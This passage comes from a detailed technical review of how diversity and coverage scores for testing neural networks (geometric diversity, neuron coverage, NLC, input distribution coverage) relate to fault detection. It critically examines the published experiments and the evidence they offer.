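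Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on text. They built sequences of five datasets of 10,000 items each, in which only one of the three components increased. In one sequence for disparity, every dataset had sentences from 50 Wikipedia topics, but the topics came from 10 broad domains in the first dataset and 50 in the last. A network turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that plays the same role as the VGG-16 features. For each measure, Su and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between its scores and the intended order of the datasets. They also ran the test on artificial points, without text or an embedding network.

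A measure called Log-Determinant ordered the disparity sets of artificial points perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00, but its correlation on real sentences was 0.24. Judging by its name, it may be related to GD, but it can't be the same formula, because GD would be zero for 10,000 items with 384 features. The result is still a reason not to assume that GD's clean rise with the number of classes would carry over to subtler differences. The Vendi score did better on the real sentences, with an average correlation of 0.77 over the three components. The best measure, which builds a graph of the items, reached 0.88.

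Some of the drop may come from off-topic sentences. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that about 18% were not about their supposed topic. Su and colleagues argue that this affects all five sets in a sequence about equally, so it should not change their order.

### Combinations of learned features

None of these scores identifies which kinds of frame are missing. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, return to a list of targets but derive it from the inputs. Their method, abbreviated IDC, is unrelated to Importance-Driven Coverage, which has the same abbreviation.

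The method uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained without labels. One network, the encoder, compresses each input into a few numbers called latent variables, and the other rebuilds the input from them. Training also pushes the distribution of each latent variable towards a standard bell curve, which gives the expected frequency of each value in advance.

Dola and colleagues illustrate this with dSprites, a collection of artificial black-and-white images of simple shapes. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but the autoencoder describes it with six latent variables. Five correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Changing the shape variable turns an ellipse into a heart and then a diamond. The sixth does not vary with the images, so the method discards it as noise.

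The method then divides each remaining variable into intervals, so each test input falls into one interval per variable. Covering every combination of intervals is rarely possible, since ten variables with five intervals each produce 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. The method therefore counts smaller combinations, such as all pairs. Ten variables form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, which makes 1,125 targets, and a single input covers 45 of them. The tester with 100 driving frames could cover all 1,125 if she had the right ones.

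input distribution coverage = combinations reached by the test set / combinations that can occur

Dola and colleagues use the known shape of the latent space to estimate how many combinations can occur. In many dimensions, almost all points drawn from bell curves lie in a shell at a certain distance from the centre. Few images are close to average in every variable at once, or extreme in every variable at once. The method counts only combinations that touch the shell, and the user decides how thick the shell is. A shell that holds 99.999% of the probability requires much more thorough testing than one that holds 95%.

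An earlier proposal, *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), also divided latent variables into sections, but its main criterion required tests to cover every full combination of sections. Dola and colleagues object that for some datasets this means about 10⁸¹ targets. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) later used the latent combinations to generate new test inputs, including rare ones.

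Input distribution coverage never falls when the tester adds an input, and it has a maximum. But it requires the training data, because the autoencoder has to learn from the same inputs as the tested network. Testers may not have that data, for example at a hospital that bought its classifier, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues ruled out scores that depend on it.

A filter also removes inputs that look foreign to the training data before counting starts. It trains the encoder a little further on the single test input and rejects the input if this makes the input much more probable. *TEASMA* (2023), which proposes a way to judge whether a test set is adequate, describes the resulting coverage as more accurate than coverage that includes foreign inputs. The filter clearly helps with strange images from a test generator, but if the training data for a driving network contained no snow, it may also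 reject real snowy frames, which the tester needs most. Dola and colleagues set the filter's threshold for dSprites using digits, clothes, blank images and noise as examples of foreign inputs. A threshold based on such obvious examples may be unreliable for borderline cases like snow.

### The choice of features

Aghababaeyan and colleagues define a feature as an activation value of VGG-16, so their scores also depend on what a network has learned. The main change is that this network is not the model being tested. They acknowledge that poor features could weaken their study, but argue that VGG-16 is accurate, widely used and trained on a very large dataset.

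That reply works well for photographs of animals and vehicles but less well for other tasks. A network that names objects has little need to distinguish a road that bends left from one that bends right, since both are roads, but a steering network must treat them differently. Dola and colleagues make a similar point about a car's front camera. If engineers train three networks on the same frames, one to predict collisions, one steering and one pedestrians, each will learn a different representation because each task depends on different features.

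They conclude that the representation should come from the inputs alone, without labels. This removes the bias towards one task but introduces a bias towards large regions of the image. An autoencoder learns to rebuild images, so a large patch of sky affects its error more than a distant cyclist who fills a few pixels. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* also notes that nobody can control which human-understandable feature each latent variable learns. Dola and colleagues accept this and say their method doesn't need interpretable features, but a tester who wants to know which frames to collect next probably needs them.

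Su and colleagues show how much the choice of embedding network can matter. When they replaced theirs with one that responds to writing style, the measures no longer captured differences in topic. Even networks built to represent meaning gave different results from one another. The average distance between two items, the most common measure in research on text, responded weakly to both variety and balance with one network, reasonably well to both with a second, and strongly to balance but weakly to variety with a third.

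An outside network still has two advantages over the tested one. It is the same for every model, so a tester can compare the scores of two test sets without asking which model or training run produced them. It also probably misses different features. If VGG-16 responds to cyclists and the driving network does not, adding cyclists to a test set can raise GD without raising a score based on the driving network's activations. This second advantage shrinks if engineers adapted the driving network from VGG-16, since the two may then miss the same features. Guo and colleagues note that many models are built on such pretrained networks.

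Another option is to describe inputs by attributes that people can name. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 method for self-driving systems, Test Suite Instance Space Adequacy, which finds the features of driving scenarios that most affect safety and uses them to place every scenario on a two-dimensional map. Its scores include the area that the test scenarios span and the share of the whole map that this area covers. The map's axes relate to safety, whereas VGG-16 features and latent variables may not. But finding the features that affect safety requires results from earlier tests, and a two-dimensional map can place two quite different scenarios next to each other. Someone also has to choose which attributes to record, and may miss some that matter.

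### Different inputs, same behaviour

Suppose the tester picks 100 frames of the same straight road under 100 different skies. Their VGG-16 features may differ a lot, which gives a high GD. But if the driving network ignores the sky, it processes all 100 frames in the same way and outputs the same steering angle. Conversely, the slightly darkened image that made a network steer into the guardrail probably had almost the same features as the original, so adding it to the set would bring GD close to zero.

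Aghababaeyan and colleagues measured how closely GD correlates with seven activation-based coverage criteria, using random sets of 100 to 1,000 images and five combinations of model and dataset. Of the 175 correlations, 159 were not statistically significant and only 13 were significant and positive. Chance would produce about four significant positive correlations at the usual 5% threshold. They conclude that GD and coverage are generally not correlated.

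Random sets of the same size from the same collection all have a similar mix of images, so neither score can vary much between them, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Comparing 100 motorway frames with 100 varied ones might show a much stronger link. A tester also cannot tell from the result which of the two scores to distrust. Aghababaeyan and colleagues blame coverage, partly because they found that GD was associated with estimated faults and coverage mostly was not.

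A few frames with different skies still help a tester find out whether the network uses the sky to steer. But once she knows, frames with other new skies count just as much toward GD, because GD is calculated without any information about the tested network.

A tester with access to the network could use both kinds of score. Kim and colleagues describe input distribution coverage as a complement to activation-based criteria because it captures the diversity of the inputs. The tester might choose 1,000 varied frames by their features, run the network on them, and label only 100 whose activations differ. But the network that never learned to detect cyclists gives nearly the same activations with and without one, so the second step would discard the frame with the cyclist as a duplicate. It would be safer to use the activations only to add frames that the first step missed.

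## Whether higher scores mean more faults found

The tester with 100 driving frames can alter existing frames and keep the versions that raise a diversity score, or she can use the score to choose among frames a camera has already recorded. Altered frames can make a network fail for reasons unrelated to the score, so these failures do not show that the score helps her choose recorded frames.

### Errors in every region

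The main argument against the early evidence comes from Li, Ma and colleagues (2019). They found adversarial examples throughout the small regions that criteria such as KMNC define, so a program that alters images to fool the network can find errors in any of them. The natural images that a network gets wrong are scattered thinly among these regions. They conclude that the errors reported in earlier work probably came from this adversarial search rather than from high coverage.

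A fair test of whether a coverage goal helps find faults runs the same search with and without the goal. Suppose a program alters 1,000 images, 800 of them fool the network, and coverage rises from 40% to 60%. This doesn't show that the goal helped, because the same program without it might have fooled the network 900 times. When Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore with and without its neuron coverage term, it found fewer disagreements with the term. NLC produced more mispredictions than random changes, but random changes are a weak baseline because they aren't chosen to cause errors.

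Li, Ma and colleagues found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of natural images a network misclassified. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. Aghababaeyan and colleagues summarise this work as showing that coverage correlated with misclassifications when the test sets included adversarial inputs, but not when they contained only natural ones.

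### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the coverage goal directly by adding it to two existing attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change δ to an image x that makes the network err. In the extended version, the attack minimises

c × L(x + δ) + size(δ) + λ × Σ D(activations of the layer for x + δ, uniform)

L measures how far the attack is from causing a wrong answer, and size(δ) is the largest change to any pixel. The constant c sets the balance between these two. In the last term, which is new, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and the sum runs over the layers that the user targets. For a layer of four neurons, D is log 4, or about 1.39, if only one is active, and zero if all four are equally active. Minimising D therefore pushes inactive neurons to activate, and a larger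 λ makes the push stronger.

The second attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), increases the network's error as much as it can while keeping every pixel's change below a fixed limit. Harel-Canada and colleagues extended it in the same way. The new term raised NC by an average of 17% of its original value at threshold 0.2 and 23% at threshold 0.75. But on the steering network Dave-2, NC at threshold 0.75 fell by an average of 16%, perhaps because the term lowers the activation of very active neurons as well as raising that of inactive ones.

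The experiment covered eight networks, four for handwritten digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two for steering. Each test suite started as 100 images, split equally among the classes. The researchers produced 2,095 suites by varying λ, the targeted layer and the attack settings. They calculated how NC correlated with three desirable qualities of a test suite. The first is defect detection, the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. For the steering networks, they divided the angles into two-degree intervals to count errors in the same way.

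The second quality is naturalness, measured with two scores from research on image generation. The Inception Score is high when another network recognises each image clearly and the set contains many kinds of object. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals. Neither score suits handwritten digits, so naturalness was not measured for the digit networks. The third quality is output impartiality, which is how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

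| Quality | Strong positive correlation with NC | Negative correlation with NC |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The 64 correlations for defect detection cover eight networks, two attacks and four neuron coverage (NC) thresholds. Only two are strong, 0.76 and 0.75, and both come from one digit-recognition network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. Under the PGD attack, the same network's correlations at those thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10.

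However, one column of the table counts positive correlations only if they are at least 0.7, while the other counts negative correlations of any strength. In the full results for defect detection, 23 correlations are positive, 33 are negative and 8 are zero or have no value. Of these, 9 positive and 10 negative correlations have a magnitude of at least 0.3. NC is therefore an unreliable guide to the number of errors, but these counts don't show that raising NC usually reduces that number.

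The results for different values of the weight λ are better evidence that pursuing higher NC has a drawback. The attacks succeeded on an average of 65% of images with λ at 0, 53% with λ at 1, and only 35% with λ at 100,000. But any additional goal could have a similar effect, even a pointless one such as making the image bluer, because the attack must then compromise between goals. The loss of naturalness may have the same explanation, since the new term rewards further changes to the image. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about natural frames that happen to have high NC.

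Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly claim only a lack of correlation, not of causation. They warn against using neuron coverage as a goal for generating tests, but they don't call it useless. They compare their finding with earlier work by Inozemtseva and colleagues, who questioned whether code coverage in ordinary software correlates with detecting defects. They recommend that test generators aim for errors, naturalness and impartiality together.

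### Training on the generated tests

Generated tests might also be useful for repairing a network. If tests with high coverage expose different weaknesses, training the network further on them should make it more robust. *An Empirical Study on Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found no such gain in robustness to adversarial attacks.

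In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues compared coverage-guided generation with gradient-based attacks, which calculate the pixel changes that increase the network's error fastest. The gradient-based attacks were better at both uncovering errors and improving robustness. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They added a larger network, higher-resolution images and more generation methods, and confirmed that coverage-guided methods were less effective.

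One result from these two studies is more favourable to coverage-guided generation. Training on images from gradient-based attacks did not repair the errors that coverage-guided methods had found, so the two kinds of method may expose different weaknesses. Yan and colleagues' explanation was that coverage-guided programs can alter images in ways that gradient-based attacks cannot. Yang and colleagues restricted the coverage-guided programs to changes that gradient-based methods can also make, and the training still did not repair the errors. This weakens Yan and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't establish that coverage is the cause.

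Results from Enki, a generator Langford and Cheng published in 2021, also support using some form of diversity. Enki looks for types of image alteration that affect a network in different ways, as measured by its performance, NC and pattern of activations. According to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, Enki's images lowered accuracy more than those from random generation or from DeepTest, an earlier coverage-guided program, and training on Enki's images improved the networks. NC was only one of the three measures Enki used, so this comparison doesn't show how much NC contributed.

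### Grouping mispredictions into faults

These generation experiments all measure success by mispredictions or robustness, but many mispredictions can share one cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore compared scores with the number of faults that natural test sets reveal. In preliminary experiments, they had found no significant correlation between the misprediction rate and any score, whether based on inputs or activations.

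To estimate the number of faults, they collected all the images a network misclassified, from both its training and test data. They described each image by its 512 VGG-16 features, plus its true class and the wrongly predicted class. They used UMAP to compress these 514 numbers into fewer while keeping similar images close together. They then used a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, to find dense groups of images, and counted each group as one fault.

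The result depends on the settings of both methods, so the researchers tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each network and chose the one that gave the best-separated groups. They checked the choice with colour-coded tables of the features. They applied the procedure to six pairs of network and dataset: two for digits, two for CIFAR-10, one for pictures of clothes and one for photographed house numbers. The estimates ranged from 85 faults for LeNet-5 on digits to 187 for a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network.

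HDBSCAN leaves isolated images out of every group, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues removed these images from the count. This excluded 101 of the clothes network's 1,157 mispredicted test images. The researchers accept the loss because faults that cause frequent errors matter more to testers. But an isolated error may be the only sign of a rare fault, and a diverse test set should find rare faults too.

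To check whether the images in a group share a cause, they retrained a network on its original training data plus 85% of the group's images, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other groups. They did this for the ten largest groups of each CIFAR-10 network and repeated every test five times. The original networks had misclassified all of these images, so accuracy on them started at zero.

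| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same group | Accuracy on other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

For all 20 groups, retraining helped much more within the group than outside it. The images in a group therefore share something that extra training can correct. Fahmy and colleagues had earlier reported that retraining six networks on images from similar groups improved their accuracy.

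However, a single group may contain errors with different causes. Because the features include the true and predicted class, one group could consist mostly of cats that the network took for dogs. Extra training on some of these cats would probably help with the others, even if their errors had different causes. With ten classes there are 90 ways to mistake one class for another, and *Adaptive Test Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Gao et al., 2022) counts each of these as a type of fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues regard their groups as finer and better validated. To support that claim fully, they would have to retrain on one group and test on another with the same pair of classes. Their average over all other groups does not show this comparison separately.

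It is also unclear how much of the improvement on other groups comes from repairing related faults. Retraining a network can change its predictions on borderline images even without new data, and retraining on the original data alone would measure that effect. Small groups also remain unchecked. The 12-layer network averages about 15 mispredicted images per group, so holding back 15% would leave only two to test.

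### Correlations with the estimated faults

The main experiment used 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. For each set, the researchers calculated the scores and counted the fault groups that contained at least one of its images. They then calculated the rank correlation between each score and the fault count, which is 1 if both rank the 60 sets in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They did this for six combinations of network and dataset at all five sizes, which gave 30 correlations for each score.

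| Score | Significant positive correlations with faults |
|---|---|
| GD | 30 of 30 |
| STD (standard deviation of the features) | 10 of 30 |
| KMNC | 5 of 30 |
| TKNC | 4 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 of 30 |
| NC | 2 of 30 |
| NBC | 2 of 30 |
| SNAC | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 of 30 |

The seven activation criteria correlated positively and significantly with fault detection in 18 of 210 cases. Chance alone would produce about five such cases, so some of the 18 may reflect a real but weak link. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection and recommend GD instead.

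GD is more consistent, but its correlations are modest. They ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, with an average of 0.31, for the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, the two digit networks and the clothes network. A correlation in this range means that, of two random test sets of the same size, the one with the higher GD reveals more faults about 58% to 63% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers attribute the weak correlations partly to their rough way of counting faults, and a noisy count would lower the correlations for every score.

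The exceptions among the activation criteria don't form a clear pattern. On the 12-layer network, TKNC had correlations of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.27 for sets of 200, 300 and 400 images, about as high as GD's 0.32, 0.25 and 0.31. For 1,000 images it dropped to almost zero. On the digit network LeNet-1, NBC had a correlation of −0.30 for sets of 100 images and 0.32 for sets of 200, so a tester relying on it would have had to know in advance which set size to use.

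GD's correlations, by contrast, vary surprisingly little. With 60 sets, chance alone should give such correlations a standard deviation of about 0.12, but the 20 values for those four networks have a standard deviation of only 0.04. Random sets of 100 images from a collection of 10,000 share very few images, so overlap between the test sets is unlikely to explain the uniformity. Another team could check whether GD is really this steady by repeating the experiment with fresh samples.

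The comparison also omits several scores. Aghababaeyan and colleagues left out Importance-Driven Coverage because its code produced errors on their networks, and contacting its developers did not resolve them. They also left out sign-sign coverage, which gave different results from those in the original paper, as well as NLC and neuron path coverage. The study therefore covers only surprise coverage and the criteria that count activated neurons or sections, with one setting for each. For example, it tested NC only at a threshold of 0.1, although the choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two sets.

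The two digit-recognition networks were right on only 84.5% and 87.85% of the test images, although networks of this design can reach about 99%. A well-trained network makes fewer errors, so the link between diversity and faults could be stronger or weaker in such a network.

KMNC accounted for six of the few significant positive correlations between GD and the activation criteria. It also had the most correlations with faults of any activation criterion, so it may measure some of the same variety as GD. For the 12-layer network and LeNet-1, the published significance values for the comparison with GD correspond to fewer than 50 test sets rather than 60, which makes weak correlations even harder to detect.

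Computing time is unlikely to affect which score a tester chooses if they only want to compare two sets. For 400 digits on LeNet-5, each score took between 0.4 and 49 seconds to calculate. On ResNet20, KMNC, NBC and SNAC took about 25 times as long as the others. These differences matter when a program recalculates the score thousands of times to search for the best set. At 49 seconds each, 1,000 calculations would take more than 13 hours.

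### Possible reasons for the link with geometric diversity

GD and the fault groups both use VGG-16 features. If a test set is varied in those features, its mispredicted images probably are too, so they will fall into more groups. GD might then correlate with the number of groups even if the groups were unrelated to the causes of the mispredictions.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for this danger. They clustered the whole test collection, including the images that the network got right, and counted how many clusters each test set covered. If variety in VGG-16 features alone produced the link, sets that covered more clusters should also have revealed more faults. For the 12-layer network and LeNet-5, the eight correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and none was significant and positive. The researchers conclude that the confounding factor is absent.

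The test does not fully support that conclusion. The number of clusters that a set reaches also measures diversity in VGG-16 features, yet it did not predict faults, while GD, which uses the same features, did. Either the cluster count is too coarse to capture the relevant variety, in which case the test could not have detected the problem, or GD correlates with faults for some reason other than variety. One possible reason is that GD grows with the length of the feature vectors, so it may partly reflect images with unusually strong features, which may be harder for the network to classify.

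The mix of classes is another possible explanation. Random sets of 100 images rarely contain exactly ten from each class. A set with a more even mix should have a higher GD and can also reveal more kinds of confusion between classes, which the fault groups take into account. Repeating the experiment with the same number of images from each class in every set would remove this influence.

The lack of correlation with raw mispredictions is also hard to explain. The 12-layer network gets about 17 of every 100 test images wrong. If its 187 fault groups were equally large, those 17 images would fall into about 16 groups, so a set of 100 would contain almost as many faults as mispredictions. In a set of 1,000, about 171 mispredictions would fall into about 112 groups, and the two counts could differ much more. Yet GD's correlation with faults was 0.29 at both sizes.

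Uneven groups would widen the gap between the two counts in small sets. Another possibility is that GD correlates with mispredictions too weakly to reach significance with 60 sets, which requires a correlation of about 0.25. A correlation of 0.20 with mispredictions and 0.29 with faults would fit everything the researchers report, and the difference between those two values could easily be chance. The paper omits the preliminary results on mispredictions, so readers can't compare the figures.

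Other evidence suggests that measuring inputs alone is not enough. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl (2021) tested a criterion that counts combinations of an autoencoder's latent variables. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that this criterion revealed about as many mispredictions as the activation criteria and was no better for retraining. GD's success, if it holds up, may therefore depend on VGG-16's features or on the volume formula, and other input scores may not do as well.

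### Searching by outputs

Testers can avoid the problem of counting faults if they can define a failure exactly. *Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested networks for visual prostheses, implants that stimulate the retina or the visual cortex. Such a network converts a camera image into a pulse frequency, duration and strength for each electrode. Its output is unsafe if it breaks a limit on the charge at an electrode, the total current or the number of active electrodes, or if a pulse doesn't fit into the time available. At 100 pulses per second, for example, each pulse has 10 milliseconds, so it can't contain two phases of 6 milliseconds each.

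Downing and colleagues compared eleven ways of guiding a test program called a fuzzer. The fuzzer repeatedly picks an image, makes ten altered versions of it and records every unsafe output. When a coverage score guides the search, the fuzzer also keeps any version that raises the score, to alter again. Some of the eleven methods used no coverage score, and others used activation criteria such as NC and KMNC. The researchers also designed new scores based on the network's inputs and outputs.

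Tests guided by two of the new scores found the most, and the most varied, unsafe outputs. Both scores are based on outputs. One is higher for tests that push the stimulation towards its safety limits, and the other measures how much of the possible range of stimulation the tests reach across the electrodes. The result therefore favours guiding tests by outputs rather than by neurons, but it is not evidence that varied inputs work better than varied activations.

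A score that rewards outputs near a safety limit has an advantage over NC in finding outputs beyond that limit, because NC contains no information about the limits. Many unsafe outputs may share one cause, as mispredictions may, but searching for them directly is still sensible for a tester who can define what counts as dangerous. The tester with the steering network has no formula for the correct angle. She could limit how fast the angle may change from one frame to the next, but that would miss a network that steers smoothly into the guardrail.

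### Evidence that could settle the question

None of these studies compared the scores on networks whose faults were known in advance. A benchmark of such networks would remove the need to infer causes from groups of similar images. Engineers could supply faults they had found and repaired in real systems, along with the inputs that revealed them. Deliberately flawed networks would be easier to obtain. A team could train one driving network without images of snow and another with wrong steering angles for roundabouts, and check which test sets expose each flaw. But real faults would be more convincing, because the flaws researchers think of may differ from those that arise by accident.

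The test sets would need to be natural and equal in size. They would also need the same mix of classes or driving conditions wherever a tester could arrange that mix without a score. Researchers should then use each score to select its own test sets, because a correlation across random sets doesn't show how many more faults a tester finds by selecting for a high score. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately left selecting test sets by GD to later work.

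Diversity-based selection would need to be compared with random selection at least. A stronger baseline would be DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues published in 2020. It selects inputs for which a classifier gives similar probabilities to several classes, and in their tests it revealed more misclassifications than random or coverage-based selection. Because it doesn't measure diversity, it might pick many inputs that reveal the same fault. A benchmark with known faults would show how often that happens.

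The most useful result for the tester would be the number of separate faults found per 100 labelled images. If random sets reveal 12 faults on average and sets chosen by GD reveal 13, she might not bother to calculate GD. If the GD sets reveal 20, choosing by GD is well worth the few seconds it takes.

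## What makes one test set more diverse than another

To check whether a score measures diversity, a researcher must already know, independently of the score, which of two test sets is more diverse. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the number of classes to check geometric diversity (GD), and few people would dispute that deer and trucks together are more diverse than deer alone. Most choices are harder. For example, the tester with 100 driving frames may have to choose between four kinds of weather on one road and one kind of weather on four roads.

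Without an independent judgement of diversity, the argument that one test set is more diverse than another easily becomes circular. *DeepGD* (2023) describes a program that selects test inputs partly for high GD, then uses GD scores to test whether the selected sets are more diverse than those of other methods. The program's sets had the highest GD for every network and set size, as one would expect from how they were selected. The only independent support is the earlier check with classes, which the paper cites as evidence that GD measures actual diversity.

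### Real images and noisy copies

Yuan and colleagues needed an independent standard to compare NLC with older criteria. They could not calculate what share of all possible diversity a test set covers, because possible inputs are infinite. Instead they used three sets whose order of diversity seemed clear to them. One was the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 photographs. For another, they picked 100 of these photographs at random and made 10,000 copies with random noise, weak enough to preserve the look of the images. They made the last set the same way, but with 100,000 copies.

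Researchers ranked 10,000 real photographs as the most diverse of three image sets, followed by 100,000 noisy copies and then 10,000 noisy copies. They reasoned that the photographs are 10,000 different, meaningful pictures, while both noisy sets repeat the same 100 pictures. It is sensible to test whether a diversity criterion reproduces this ranking, because one that scores 100,000 near-copies above 10,000 real photographs could lead a tester to work on copies.

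The table gives three of the results for the image classifier ResNet50. Each figure is the coverage a test set added beyond what the training data had reached.

| Criterion | 10,000 real images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 2.15 points | 4.54 points | 2.52 points |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 8.52 points | 28.37 points | 26.96 points |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

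NLC ranked the test sets in the assumed order for all six image classifiers and for a network that classifies film reviews. The older criteria mostly gave the highest score to the 100,000 copies, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that these criteria respond to the number of inputs rather than their diversity.

Quantity can't explain the KMNC result, however, because the 10,000 noisy copies added three times as much coverage as the 10,000 real images. The noisy copies probably added more because the figures measure coverage beyond what the training data already reached. Real test photographs resemble the training photographs, so they reach few new sections of each neuron's range, while noise pushes neurons to values that the training photographs did not produce. The experiment therefore tests a mixture of diversity and novelty.

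NLC also increased with the number of copies. The two noisy sets contain the same 100 pictures with the same kind of noise, so the variances of their activations should be almost equal. Yet on the three ImageNet classifiers, NLC was eight to ten times as high for the larger set. This is probably because NLC's update rule keeps every increase and ignores every decrease, so more copies give more chances of an increase. Under the assumed ranking, this result is a success, because the 100,000 copies rank above the 10,000. That order makes sense if noise adds a little diversity and content adds much more, but Yuan and colleagues do not explain why noise should count as diversity at all.

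Yuan and colleagues made a similar judgement about a network that generates pictures. Each input is a list of random numbers plus the class of picture to generate. They reasoned that the class largely determines the network's behaviour, so they ranked 3,200 inputs from all ten CIFAR-10 classes as more diverse than 16,000 inputs from only five. The smaller set also scored higher on NLC (654 versus 281), while the larger set scored higher on most older criteria. Their ranking suits a tester who worries about missing classes, but a tester who suspects a problem within a class, such as dogs that always face the camera, would learn more from the larger set, which has 3,200 inputs per class instead of 320.

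### Whose idea of difference

In their 2026 critique of NLC, Kim and colleagues reply that nobody can rank these sets without first choosing how to judge difference. One could measure the distance between the images themselves, which partly agrees with what people see, or between their positions in an autoencoder's latent space, where a change in the numbers corresponds to a change in content. One could also compare the tested network's activations. A person sees the noisy copies as 100 pictures repeated many times, but the network may process each copy differently. Kim and colleagues therefore reject the claim that the real test set is inherently more diverse.

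They support this with an experiment on CIFAR-10. To get 100 spread-out images, they sorted the test images into 100 clusters by their activations and took the image nearest the centre of each. For each set, they calculated an averaged histogram of activations, which shows how often each range of values occurs, and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between it and the histogram for the full test set. The divergence is zero when the histograms are identical and grows as they become more different. They repeated the measurements on 20 separately trained networks.

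| Set compared with the full test set | Divergence |
|---|---|
| The 100 spread-out images themselves | 0.0000218 |
| Noisy copies of 100 random images | 0.0000587 |
| Noisy copies of the 100 spread-out images | 0.0000795 |
| Noisy copies of 100 images from one cluster | 0.0114 |

Noisy copies of 100 images from one cluster differ from the full test set more than 140 times as much as noisy copies of 100 spread-out images do. Kim and colleagues conclude that a set of noisy copies can be at least as diverse as the original, depending on which 100 images are copied.

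This shows that the activations of 10,000 noisy copies can resemble those of 10,000 real photographs, even though the copies show only 100 scenes. The comparison uses only activations, so it does not refute Yuan and colleagues' point about content.

The histogram is also a weak measure of diversity among activations because it shows how often values occur but not which values occur together in one image. The earlier classifier of cars and faces had one neuron for noses and one for red. Suppose one pair of test images contains a red car, which activates only the red neuron, and a pale face, which activates only the nose neuron. A second pair contains a face with a red nose, which activates both neurons, and a grey car, which activates neither. The two pairs have identical histograms, but only the second can expose the network's error.

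Copies of random images also had a lower divergence from the full set than copies of images chosen to be spread out. This suggests that the divergence measures how representative a set is rather than how diverse it is, because a random sample has roughly the same mix of images as the collection it comes from. Taking one image per cluster changes that mix, since a cluster of ten images then counts as much as a cluster of 500.

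Kim and colleagues' other example uses a method that places images in a latent space, groups them into clusters and counts how many clusters a test set covers. The method found 40 clusters in the CIFAR-10 test set, so 40 images, one from each cluster, get the same full score as all 10,000. One image per cluster is enough for a full score under any method that counts clusters. The result depends on how coarse the clusters are. Here the average cluster contains 250 images, and the differences between images in the same cluster don't affect the score.

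Counting clusters also reproduces part of the ranking it is meant to disprove. If the 40 clusters are equally large, 100 random images cover about 37 of them. Noisy copies that stay in their original clusters add no new ones, so the real test set still scores slightly higher than either noisy set. The two noisy sets tie, which supports the objection to ranking 100,000 copies above 10,000.

### Images that cause no errors

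Yuan and colleagues assumed another ranking when they tested whether criteria reflect a test set's ability to reveal faults. They altered 1,000 test images with adversarial attacks too small to change the network's answers. They argued that this set should have lower coverage than the original 10,000 images, because it is a tenth of the size and causes no new errors. Neuron boundary coverage and distance-based surprise coverage did not follow this ranking in several cases, while NLC always did.

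Kim and colleagues counter that the altered images are useful tests because the alterations push them towards the point where the network changes its answer, and errors may appear there when engineers retrain the network. They tested this with 101 mutants, produced by a tool called DeepCrime. Mutants are versions of a network with deliberate flaws that imitate developers' mistakes, and a test set kills a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original network. The original test set killed 44 mutants and the altered set killed 46.

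The figures show that altered images can match the originals even if they cause no errors in the current network, but not that altered images are better. Even if the altered set killed the same 44 mutants and two more, the extra two could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues also don't give the size of the altered set. If they altered all 10,000 test images, we can't tell from the result whether 1,000 altered images can match a set ten times as large. And killing mutants measures fault detection, so the experiment isn't evidence about which set is more diverse.

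### When activations and meaning disagree

Two images can look the same to a person but have very different activations. Adversarial examples are the clearest case, and noisy copies may be another. Such a pair gets a high diversity score if the score is based on activations, even though both images show the same scene. The copy doesn't help a tester who is looking for new driving conditions, but it adds little work because the original's label is also correct for it.

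The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a network that decides whether a car should brake has never learned to represent pedestrians. One of its layers has only two neurons, one responding to the curve of the road and the other to brightness, and the later layers receive only their outputs.

| Frame | Curve neuron | Brightness neuron | Correct action | Network's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
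| Empty road at noon | 0.5 | 0.8 | Drive on | Drive on |
| The same road at noon with a pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.8 | Brake | Drive on |
| The same empty road at dusk | 0.5 | 0.2 | Drive on | Drive on |

Suppose the tester can label only two frames and picks the two whose activations differ most. She will pick the dusk frame and one of the noon frames. The noon frames are tied, so she finds the error only if she happens to pick the one with the pedestrian. If she has already labelled the empty road at noon and uses the activation score to choose the next frame, she will add the dusk frame and miss the pedestrian.

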